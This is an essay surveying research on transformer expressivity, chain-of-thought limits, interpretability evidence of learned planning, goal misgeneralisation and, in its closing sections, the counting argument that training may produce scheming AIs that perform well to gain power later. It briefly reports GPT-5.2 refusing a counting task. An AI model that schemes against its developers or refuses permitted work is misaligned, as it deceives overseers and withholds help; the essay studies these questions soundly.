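In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues simulate a circuit instead, which requires only a fixed number of bits. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token and looks up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, so T tokens are enough for any circuit with T gates. The circuit is built into the network from the start, because its wiring is stored in the position embeddings.

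### What more steps add

The power of a transformer depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length n of the input. With numbers of about log n bits, the main results are:

| Tokens written | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | Every finite automaton, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| About n² | Reachability in directed graphs |
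| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the middle three rows, and Li and colleagues contributed to the first. So few tokens add nothing because a circuit can test every possible chain at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten more, each a 0 or a 1. Only 1,024 different chains are possible. For each chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit returns its answer.

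By contrast, about log n extra layers are enough to solve reachability by path doubling. An extra layer updates the list of numbers at every position in the text, while an extra token adds a single symbol.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that a slightly larger token budget always lets transformers solve more problems, provided the budget is at least as many tokens as the input has. For any reasonable budget of r tokens in this range, there is a problem that some transformer can solve with about r^1.01 tokens and none can solve with r. The proof first shows that r⁹ tokens are more powerful than r. A Turing machine can imitate a chain of r tokens in about r³ steps, and by the time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965), some problems can be solved in r⁹ steps but not in r³. A chain of r⁹ tokens can carry out those r⁹ steps. Padding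 inputs with blank symbols then shows that if r^1.01 tokens were no better than r, r^1.02 would be no better than r^1.01, and so on. After about 800 repetitions, r⁹ would be no better than r, which contradicts the first result.

The last row is the claim that transformers are Turing-complete. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs, most of which allow numbers of unlimited precision. A proof from 2026 uses ordinary softmax attention and only about log n bits of precision. All these proofs need text that can grow without limit, while real context windows have a fixed length. Physical computers have finite memory too, so this limit does not distinguish language models from other machines. Hadley objects that enlarging a network changes the function it computes. Much of this objection does not apply to a chain of thought, because a longer text adds memory without changing the weights.

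Turing-completeness is again a claim that suitable weights exist. We can't infer what a particular program does from the fact that its programming language is Turing-complete. Training can find weights that make good use of written steps, at least when the training data include the steps. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose permutations, square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. A few layers were enough when the transformers used a chain of thought, but without it they needed many layers or failed altogether.

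But a model that can carry out a procedure may still not use it. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether a string contained more ones than zeros. With internal reasoning switched on, the model was almost always right. When they switched it off and told the model to count step by step in its answer, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

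### How many steps a problem needs

Theorists have also proved lower bounds on chain length for particular problems. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that parity, the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and reachability all require chains at least proportional to the length of the input. Their proof applies to transformers in which each attention head reads only the token with the highest score.

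The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each number inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so fixing those few is enough to determine each token of the chain. Suppose each token requires fixing at most 100 bits, and 500,000 bits are still free. Determining a chain of 1,000 tokens then fixes at most 100,000 of them, and the answer cannot depend on the other 400,000. Parity depends on every bit, so computing it requires a longer chain. By contrast, checking whether all the bits are 1 needs no chain, because a single 0 determines the answer.

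Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits, with chains that recorded the running parity. The transformers still succeeded when the chain recorded only every second or third value, but failed when it skipped many more. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, the schoolbook method takes about N² steps, while a method based on the Fourier transform takes about N log N, close to the lower bound.

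These bounds depend on the model of attention. Tomlinson and colleagues use the BAPO model of limited information flow, in which parity needs no chain of thought. In both models, the chain for reachability must still grow at least in proportion to the number of links in the graph. In the BAPO model, searching a graph of n points takes at most about n² tokens.

Long chains take a lot of compute, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones, but a chain whose length is proportional to the input is still possible. An ordinary program that searches a map also needs time proportional to the map's size just to read it.

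### A theorem against agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the amount of computation in a single pass. A pass over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes on the order of N²d operations, regardless of content. Their example is a small Llama model that performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt. Their theorem is that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n < N, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem and conclude that no model can correctly carry out a task that takes more than N²d steps. They also claim that agents cannot reliably check each other's work on such tasks.

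*Wired* featured the paper in January 2026. Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, then described it as claiming to prove that there is a ceiling agents will never break through. The article also quotes Vishal Sikka saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", which contradicts its headline.

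The main error is comparing the whole task with a single pass. A model that writes T tokens makes T passes, so by the Sikkas' own estimate it performs at least T × N²d operations, and T can grow with the difficulty of the task. Tomlinson and colleagues give a sound version of the argument. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) steps and a pass takes about n², the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. For example, a problem that requires n⁵ steps needs at least about n³ tokens. This is the minimum length for a correct answer, and a model that can write enough tokens may be able to reach it.

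The paper's examples have problems of their own. One is matrix multiplication, which by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. For two 100 by 100 matrices, that makes a million. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which is 20,000 numbers, so N² is already 400 million before we multiply by d. By the Sikkas' formula, one pass performs far more arithmetic than the task needs, and writing out the answer takes at least 10,000 passes. (Whether the network has weights that put this arithmetic to the right use is a separate question, which a count of operations cannot answer.)

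The time hierarchy theorem also doesn't identify which problems take a long time to solve. It guarantees that some problems need a given amount of time, but as Tomlinson and colleagues note, theorists have almost no useful lower bounds of this kind for specific problems. Matrix multiplication doesn't need n³ time, since faster methods have existed since 1969. The paper also lists counting the strings of length k that can be formed from n tokens as too hard, because listing them takes exponential time. But the count is simply nᵏ, or 1,024 for two tokens and length ten, which one can calculate without listing the strings.

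Their example of checking another agent's work is the travelling salesperson problem. They rule out heuristics and other shortcuts in advance, so confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with every other route, about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. A well-known exact method from 1962 needs roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or about 420 million, and an agent with access to a computer could write and run a program for it.

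Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* argues that the proof does not cover the code that agents write and run or the solvers they call. The essay blames those who popularise such results and calls the mathematics fine. That is too generous in this case, because the theorem itself overreaches by explicitly including any "LLM-based agent". Guo, who also argues for a hard ceiling on reasoning, reports that systems with tools outperform reasoning models on a software benchmark at about a third of the cost per task.

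A model given a task that needs more computation than it can do can still avoid a wrong answer by saying that it does not know, offering an approximate solution, or asking for more time. Landymore mentions that OpenAI's researchers say models can abstain, but objects that popular chatbots hardly ever do. That is a fair complaint about how companies train their chatbots, but no complexity theorem implies that chatbots will rarely abstain. The Sikkas also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly, so even if their theorem were true, it would not imply that the model's answers are wrong.

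### The Sikkas on reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka anticipate the reply that reasoning models write many tokens before they answer. They say that "intuitively" they don't believe this overcomes the limits, and they promise a more rigorous analysis. Their first reason is that each token still comes from the same basic operation, and even a single step may require too complex a computation. Their second is that the token budget is far smaller than many tasks would require.

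The worry about single steps does not hold in general, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction divides any polynomial-time computation into steps small enough for a fixed transformer to do each in one pass. A trained model might still attempt too much in one step, as GPT-5.2 did when it jumped to a total, but that would be a failure of the particular model, which better training could correct.

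The point about budgets is right. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, which would overflow a context window of 256,000 tokens even at one token per move. The Sikkas cite a 2025 paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of this puzzle. But such limits apply to tasks where the computation required grows exponentially, and they affect people and ordinary computers as well. A model can also avoid writing out the moves by writing a short program that generates them. The headlines claimed that agents fail at tasks requiring modest computation, which does not follow from these limits.

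The Sikkas concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. Many agents are systems of that kind, so this concession is hard to reconcile with a theorem about all agents.

### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who researches automated planning at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models cannot plan. His argument is about what models actually do and draws little on complexity theory. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes his more recent position. He accepts that reasoning models often work, and calls these "wondrous times", but thinks they work by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the written steps make a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling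 helps people jog their memory, but they are not the procedure that produced it. Models follow procedures only up to an "inference horizon", which depends on their training and is further out in newer models.

Kambhampati's lab found that a model trained on incorrect or irrelevant steps did as well on a formal reasoning task as one trained on correct steps. A model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. Quanta Magazine also describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers, and another in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

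He and colleagues, however, found that chains matter a great deal. They erased the finished chains of open reasoning models just before the models answered mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the tokens was as damaging as erasing the whole chain. This evidence is limited because a finished chain often states the answer, so erasing it may simply remove a result the model had already written down. The experiment shows that the model could not produce that result again in one pass, but not how it first reached it.

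Their tests on small transformers are more informative. The transformers had to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, no fixed number of passes can do better than guessing on long inputs, and a guess is right one time in 60. Transformers trained to write out the running result after each rearrangement solved the task at every length, but fell to chance without this chain of results. They must therefore have used the chain to carry out the sequential computation.

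These findings are compatible with those from Kambhampati's lab. A chain can be necessary for a computation even if its words mean nothing to a human reader, since the proofs by He and colleagues do not require it to be readable or accurate about how the model reached its answer. Dots can help only with problems that shallow circuits can already solve, because they carry no results from one pass to the next. A model's answer can be unaffected by half the steps and still depend on the others. So Kambhampati is right that readable steps are poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the claim that their content hardly matters is too strong for tasks that require many dependent steps.

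Reachability is a simple test of route-finding. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 graphs of up to 101 points, with 250 positive and 250 negative cases at each size. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the graphs grew. With reasoning, it was almost perfect at every setting, and the number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. They also switched off the internal reasoning and limited the number of words in the visible steps. Limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy on the largest graphs. When they asked the model to think step by step, it wrote out a graph search without being told which method to use.

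This counts against the unqualified claim that language models cannot do what planning requires. The test is narrow, though, because the model only has to say whether a route exists, and graph search is a textbook procedure that its training data surely contained. Still, if the model reproduces the steps accurately on a new graph, and each step depends on the ones before, it has carried out the search. This holds even if, as Kambhampati could argue, the model had absorbed what such searches look like from its training data.

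### Tasks that take people many hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on longer and more varied tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated the best model's horizon at about an hour, on mostly software tasks. Horizons have since grown to many hours.

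An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person many hours can do functional work. The measurements are also strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan, if that means they cannot complete long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They are weaker evidence against Vishal Sikka's remark to *Wired* that "there is no way they can be reliable", because a model fails half the time on tasks of the length that defines its horizon, and many employers would not tolerate that from an agent working alone.

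A time horizon also does not show how a model succeeds. Two agents could have the same horizon even if one compares several approaches before writing any code and the other starts with the most familiar approach and fixes whatever fails the tests. Only the first agent is planning under the definition in the background section.

A system can meet that definition through the text it writes, even if no single pass does. Suppose an agent writes down three routes, adds up the length of each, and takes the shortest. It has planned, provided that the written totals determined its choice. Kambhampati's results are a good reason to test that condition. One could swap the shortest route's total with another before the agent decides and see whether its choice changes. If it does not, the written totals did not determine the choice, which came from somewhere else in the network.

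## What has been found inside trained networks

Swapping the totals an agent has written down tests whether they determined its choice. Researchers can run a similar test inside a network by changing its activations, the numbers its units output as it runs. They have looked for planners this way in game-playing networks and language models. These experiments give more direct evidence than any theorem about what training might produce.

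### Reading a plan, changing it, and giving it time

Many studies begin with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict something, such as which way an agent will leave a certain square later in a game. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information needed for the prediction. But the probe itself may have computed the plan, because the activations also encode the board, and a powerful enough classifier could work out a route from that. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input.

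Information that a simple probe can read may not affect the network's behaviour, and may not be a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future outputs, although counting in twos takes no planning.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher sets some activations to zero, adds a vector to them, or replaces them with activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If an agent then follows the route that the altered activations encode, those activations helped to cause its behaviour. Almost any large change disturbs a network, so a good experiment also includes random changes of the same size for comparison.

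A delivery robot with a memorised route would pass both tests, because a probe could read its next ten turns from memory and editing that memory would send the robot down another street. To rule out a stored route, researchers need evidence that the network assembles the plan when it acts. One sign is that the plan improves when the network runs longer on the same input, since extra time would not improve a memorised route. This test works only for networks whose running time can vary, and it does not identify the method they use. Finding the method requires tracing the computation, as Saparov and colleagues did for their graph-searching transformers.

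### A Sokoban agent without a built-in planner

Bush and colleagues combined all three kinds of evidence in a study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their agent uses a design called DRC, which has no built-in search procedure or separate model of the game. It has three layers, each with a memory of 32 grids that line up with the board, and it runs through all the layers three times before every move.

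For each square, one probe predicted which direction the next box to leave it would go (up, down, left or right), or that no box would leave it again. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers stored for that square and had 160 weights, yet both did far better than probes trained on the board.

The directions that the probes read usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. At the start of a level, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. These were selected examples, so Bush and colleagues also measured the effect of extra time. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers without new information.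 Over these runs, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour steadily improved. During training, this kind of plan appeared at about the time when the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time before acting.

The interventions added the probes' vectors to the agent's memory in levels built with a short route and a long one. One vector marked the squares of the short route as never to be used, and another pointed the agent onto the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of levels. When the aim was to redirect a box, the probes' vectors succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of levels at the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random ones. Success rates for the random vectors varied widely, so the result for boxes at the first layer is fairly weak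 evidence, but the other results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on these plans.

### How the agent builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent with the same architecture, trained for two billion steps, and found that they could read its plans without probes. Of the 96 grids in its memory, which they call channels, 59 hold parts of routes. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the agent can store two plans for the same square, one for each period.

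To test these labels, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the gap.

The routes grow through kernels, small tables of weights that the network applies at every square to combine its values with those of neighbouring squares. Suppose a target lies in column 6 of a clear row. A box in column 5 would need a push to the right to reach it, so the "box right" channel becomes active there. A kernel copies this activity to column 4, then to column 3, and so on back towards a box. Other kernels extend routes forwards from the boxes, and others make routes turn corners. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights, so a route tends to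 turn only when it cannot continue straight. The kernels thus encode where each push would move a box, so the network has learned part of a model of the game that was not built into it.

Walls produce negative activity. When a route runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative values back along the route and erase it as far as the last junction, where another direction can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive. In the long-term channels, this stopped the erasure in 85% of cases, and in one level the agent's planned route then went through a wall. If two routes compete for the same box, channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. When they removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

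This meets the definition of planning in the background section, although the comparison between routes is crude. The network favours whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one, rather than adding up the length of each. When the researchers made the distance left to complete the same for a 13-square route and a 7-square route, the agent chose the longer one.

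Four more networks trained from different random starts have the same main components, so training finds this algorithm reliably, at least for this architecture. However, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes.

### Plans that fade with distance

On large boards, the activity fades as a route gets longer, and the original network cannot extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. It solved zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15. It could solve another level, which required abandoning a dead end, at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

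A simple calculation gives an idea of why. If each copy kept 90% of the activity, 35% would remain after ten squares and 21% after fifteen. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.08, and the signal would no longer fade. Taufeeque and colleagues did multiply the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, and it then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level at 40 by 40. (Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic.)

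So the limit came from the strength of a few weights, and a bound based on the architecture would not have predicted it. The network had trained on boards that were 10 by 10 including the outer walls, and nothing in that training rewarded it for maintaining longer routes.

The DRC agent is recurrent, so evidence that it plans does not refute the argument that a network without loops cannot search. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward network, a ResNet trained on Sokoban, but the detailed account of the algorithm is for the recurrent agent.

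### Looking ahead in a single forward pass

A better-known feedforward case is the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines the network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. With one forward pass per move, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

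"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines 22,500 puzzles with a single winning first move that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. In each puzzle, it replaces the activations in Leela's network, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most sensitive of the unrelated squares in each puzzle.

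One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a bigger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

These experiments followed only the best line of play, so they show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed this using puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. The score of each first move therefore seems to depend on what could follow it, and the output layer then compares the scores. Cruz also found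 effects from the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh, the player's fourth move.

The effects depended heavily on the type of position. The fifth move mattered most when the opponent's fourth move landed on the square of the player's third move, as in a capture. It hardly mattered when the fifth move landed on the square of the fourth. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. I am more confident that Leela's network looks ahead than that it searches, because nobody has traced how it generates the lines it represents.

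A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move, so a wrong move is poor evidence that it did not look ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the output layer of Leela's network to its intermediate layers to see which move each would give. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. All the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the choice towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

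Leela's network is trained to predict, in one pass, the distribution of moves that the full program's tree search examined. This is amortised optimisation in Millidge's sense, but the trained network still computes some of the future moves itself.

### Do language models plan their rhymes?

The standard test of planning in language models is a rhyming couplet, because the rhyme word comes last but the words before it have to lead up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the "rabbit" feature was suppressed, the model ended the line with "a powerful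 habit" and wrote different words leading up to it.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted the model as planning only if suppressing an early feature for a later word removed that word and changed both the next word and the words in between. No feature met this test, and those for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, so the model had improvised. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one sorting task, it wrote a comma because it was going to specify the column to sort by. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the column number, it closed the bracket instead.

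In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding a vector for a new rhyme at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. When they then removed the first line and the final word, the model completed the remaining text with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had prepared for it.

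Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Changing the model's representation of the last word of the first line changes the word it has to rhyme with, so a model that improvised would respond too. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to distinguish planning from improvising by looking at the line break, where a plan for the next line might form. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, so by that measure the three looked much the same. But when Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded, and kept drawing on the rhyme word itself as they wrote.

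Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words leading up to a rhyme prepare for it. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, which the larger ones produced about 40% of the time. Then they gave the steered model both the line it had written under steering and the original line, each without its last word. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either, so the words written under steering had not made the rhyme easier to reach. They did find planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a".

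The evidence that models prepare one word ahead is therefore good, but the evidence that they plan whole lines is mixed and varies between models. Planning ability increased with model size in the tests by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues, so failures in small models are weak evidence about much larger ones. Aiming for a chosen word counts as planning in the sense used here only if the model compares that word with alternatives, and the closest evidence of this is Claude 3.5 Haiku's two candidate rhymes.

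Alternatives that a model rejects are hard to study because they never appear in its output. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for them inside a model using pairs of text-based environments in which the model made the same choice but a path it did not take continued differently. A probe identified which of the two continuations was present 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Sion rightly does not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the other path, because a different probe or layer might have revealed one.

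### Gradient descent in context

In separate work, researchers claim that transformers contain simpler optimisers. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that a transformer whose prompt contains examples of a linear relationship fits a line to them by gradient descent during the forward pass, with successive layers improving a temporary solution while the network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the value at 3. Gradient descent on the slope starts from 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first step raises the slope to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, which predicts 3. The errors on the examples are now 1 and 2, so the second step raises the slope by 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5, and the prediction becomes 4.5. A third step gives 5.25. The right answer is 6, so each step halves the prediction error.

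Whether the name fits a single layer is debatable. An attention layer can produce the first prediction directly, here as 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, without computing a slope or an error. Both descriptions give the same function, so testing the outputs cannot show which is right.

The claim can be tested in networks with more layers, because other methods improve at different rates. A version of Newton's method with the same starting point would predict 3, 4.5 and then 5.625, which differs from gradient descent only at the third step, so an experiment needs at least three layers to tell the two methods apart.

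The larger dispute is over what the result implies for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a transformer optimises a regression loss, but object that this "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". They are right that the two differ, since each step slightly adjusts one candidate solution to better fit the examples in the prompt, without predicting the outcome of any action.

### What one case can refute

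Training has produced at least one planner, the Sokoban agent, so the claim that it never does is false. Researchers have read the agent's plans, changed them, watched them improve with time and traced much of the algorithm to particular weights. Whether the agent has a goal of its own is a further question. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues studied learned to search, so the narrower claim that training never finds search in a feedforward network is also false. Leela's network makes it harder to dismiss that result as a product of artificial tasks, even though its algorithm is less well understood.

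Researchers chose Sokoban and difficult chess puzzles because they expected to find planning there, so these cases do not show how often training produces networks that plan. Such networks may still be rare. A fair estimate would require selecting networks and tasks without that expectation.

None of these discoveries follows from the universal approximation theorem, which would be true even if every network examined had turned out to improvise. The theorem concerns networks that can grow without limit, while the Sokoban agent has three layers of 32 channels and could not approximate every continuous function. The agent only needed to be able to represent one planner, and training had to find it.

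## Does being able to represent a goal make having it likely?

A planner needs a goal, and training may reward several goals equally. Expressivity theorems give no reason to expect the planner to learn one of these goals rather than another.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that went to the coin would earn the same reward as one that went right.

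Let W_coin be the set of weights that make the agent go to the coin wherever it is, and W_right the set that make it go to the right-hand end. An expressivity result shows only that neither set is empty if the network is large enough. The training reward does not distinguish between the two sets either. If μ(W) is the probability that a training run ends somewhere in W, the odds that the agent goes right rather than to the coin are μ(W_right)/μ(W_coin). Knowing that neither set is empty does not constrain this ratio.

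When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong thing. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The coin had some influence, because the agents missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have. "Go right" is one description of what they learned, but "head for the tall wall at the end" would have fitted the training levels equally well. Further experiments favoured "go right".

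Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues conclude that misgeneralisation depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method.

### From possible to predictable

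Later theorems make the problem more precise but leave those biases out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the same corner in 99% of the training mazes and the total reward per maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to that corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the best may produce this mouse. The paper states that this shows misgeneralisation is possible and does not model inductive bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar lemma for training environments in which two goals have the same optimal policies, and it also concludes that training "may" produce an agent with the wrong goal.

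So these are also existence results, but about what training might produce. By comparison, making 2% of the training levels unusual had a large effect on the CoinRun agents, even though a policy that ignored those levels would have lost very little reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective removes the risk. An adversary chooses the mazes with the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of optimal on any mixture of the mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust but still sometimes failed. The guarantee holds only if developers can train on the unusual mazes and reward the right behaviour there.

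Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what training favours. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

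The agents generally cared more about shape than colour, and they remained attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few parameters that predicted preferences well from the training history. Their result on shape is the opposite of the yellow gem result, so such biases probably depend on the details of the network and the objects. Researchers can measure these biases and partly predict them, but Brown and Young could not have learned from any theorem about representable functions that shape would matter more.

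### More schemers than saints

The same issue arises in the debate about whether advanced AI will deceive its developers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers is that, among possible AIs whose goals lead to high reward, more are schemers than not, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins in the current episode, while a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these would give it a reason to do well in training now.

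This assumes that good performance in training is an effective way to gain power, which Carlsmith thinks is uncertain. Carlsmith also notes that the set of possible goals seems to be infinite, so the "count" has to stand for a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals.

Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" infers that an AI is probably a schemer from the claim that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, an inference Carlsmith doubts. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training may likewise favour one kind of AI. Each step of gradient descent might halve the set of candidates. If so, a bias towards non-schemers equivalent to 100 steps would offset even a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals to every other goal.

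Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Partly on these grounds, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

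### The same count predicts that networks never generalise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks only memorise. By this count there are more networks that memorise than generalise, because a network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that memorises can give any answers on them.

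One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these get every training example right. A function drawn at random from those would answer only about one new problem in 20,000 correctly, yet the trained network generalised.

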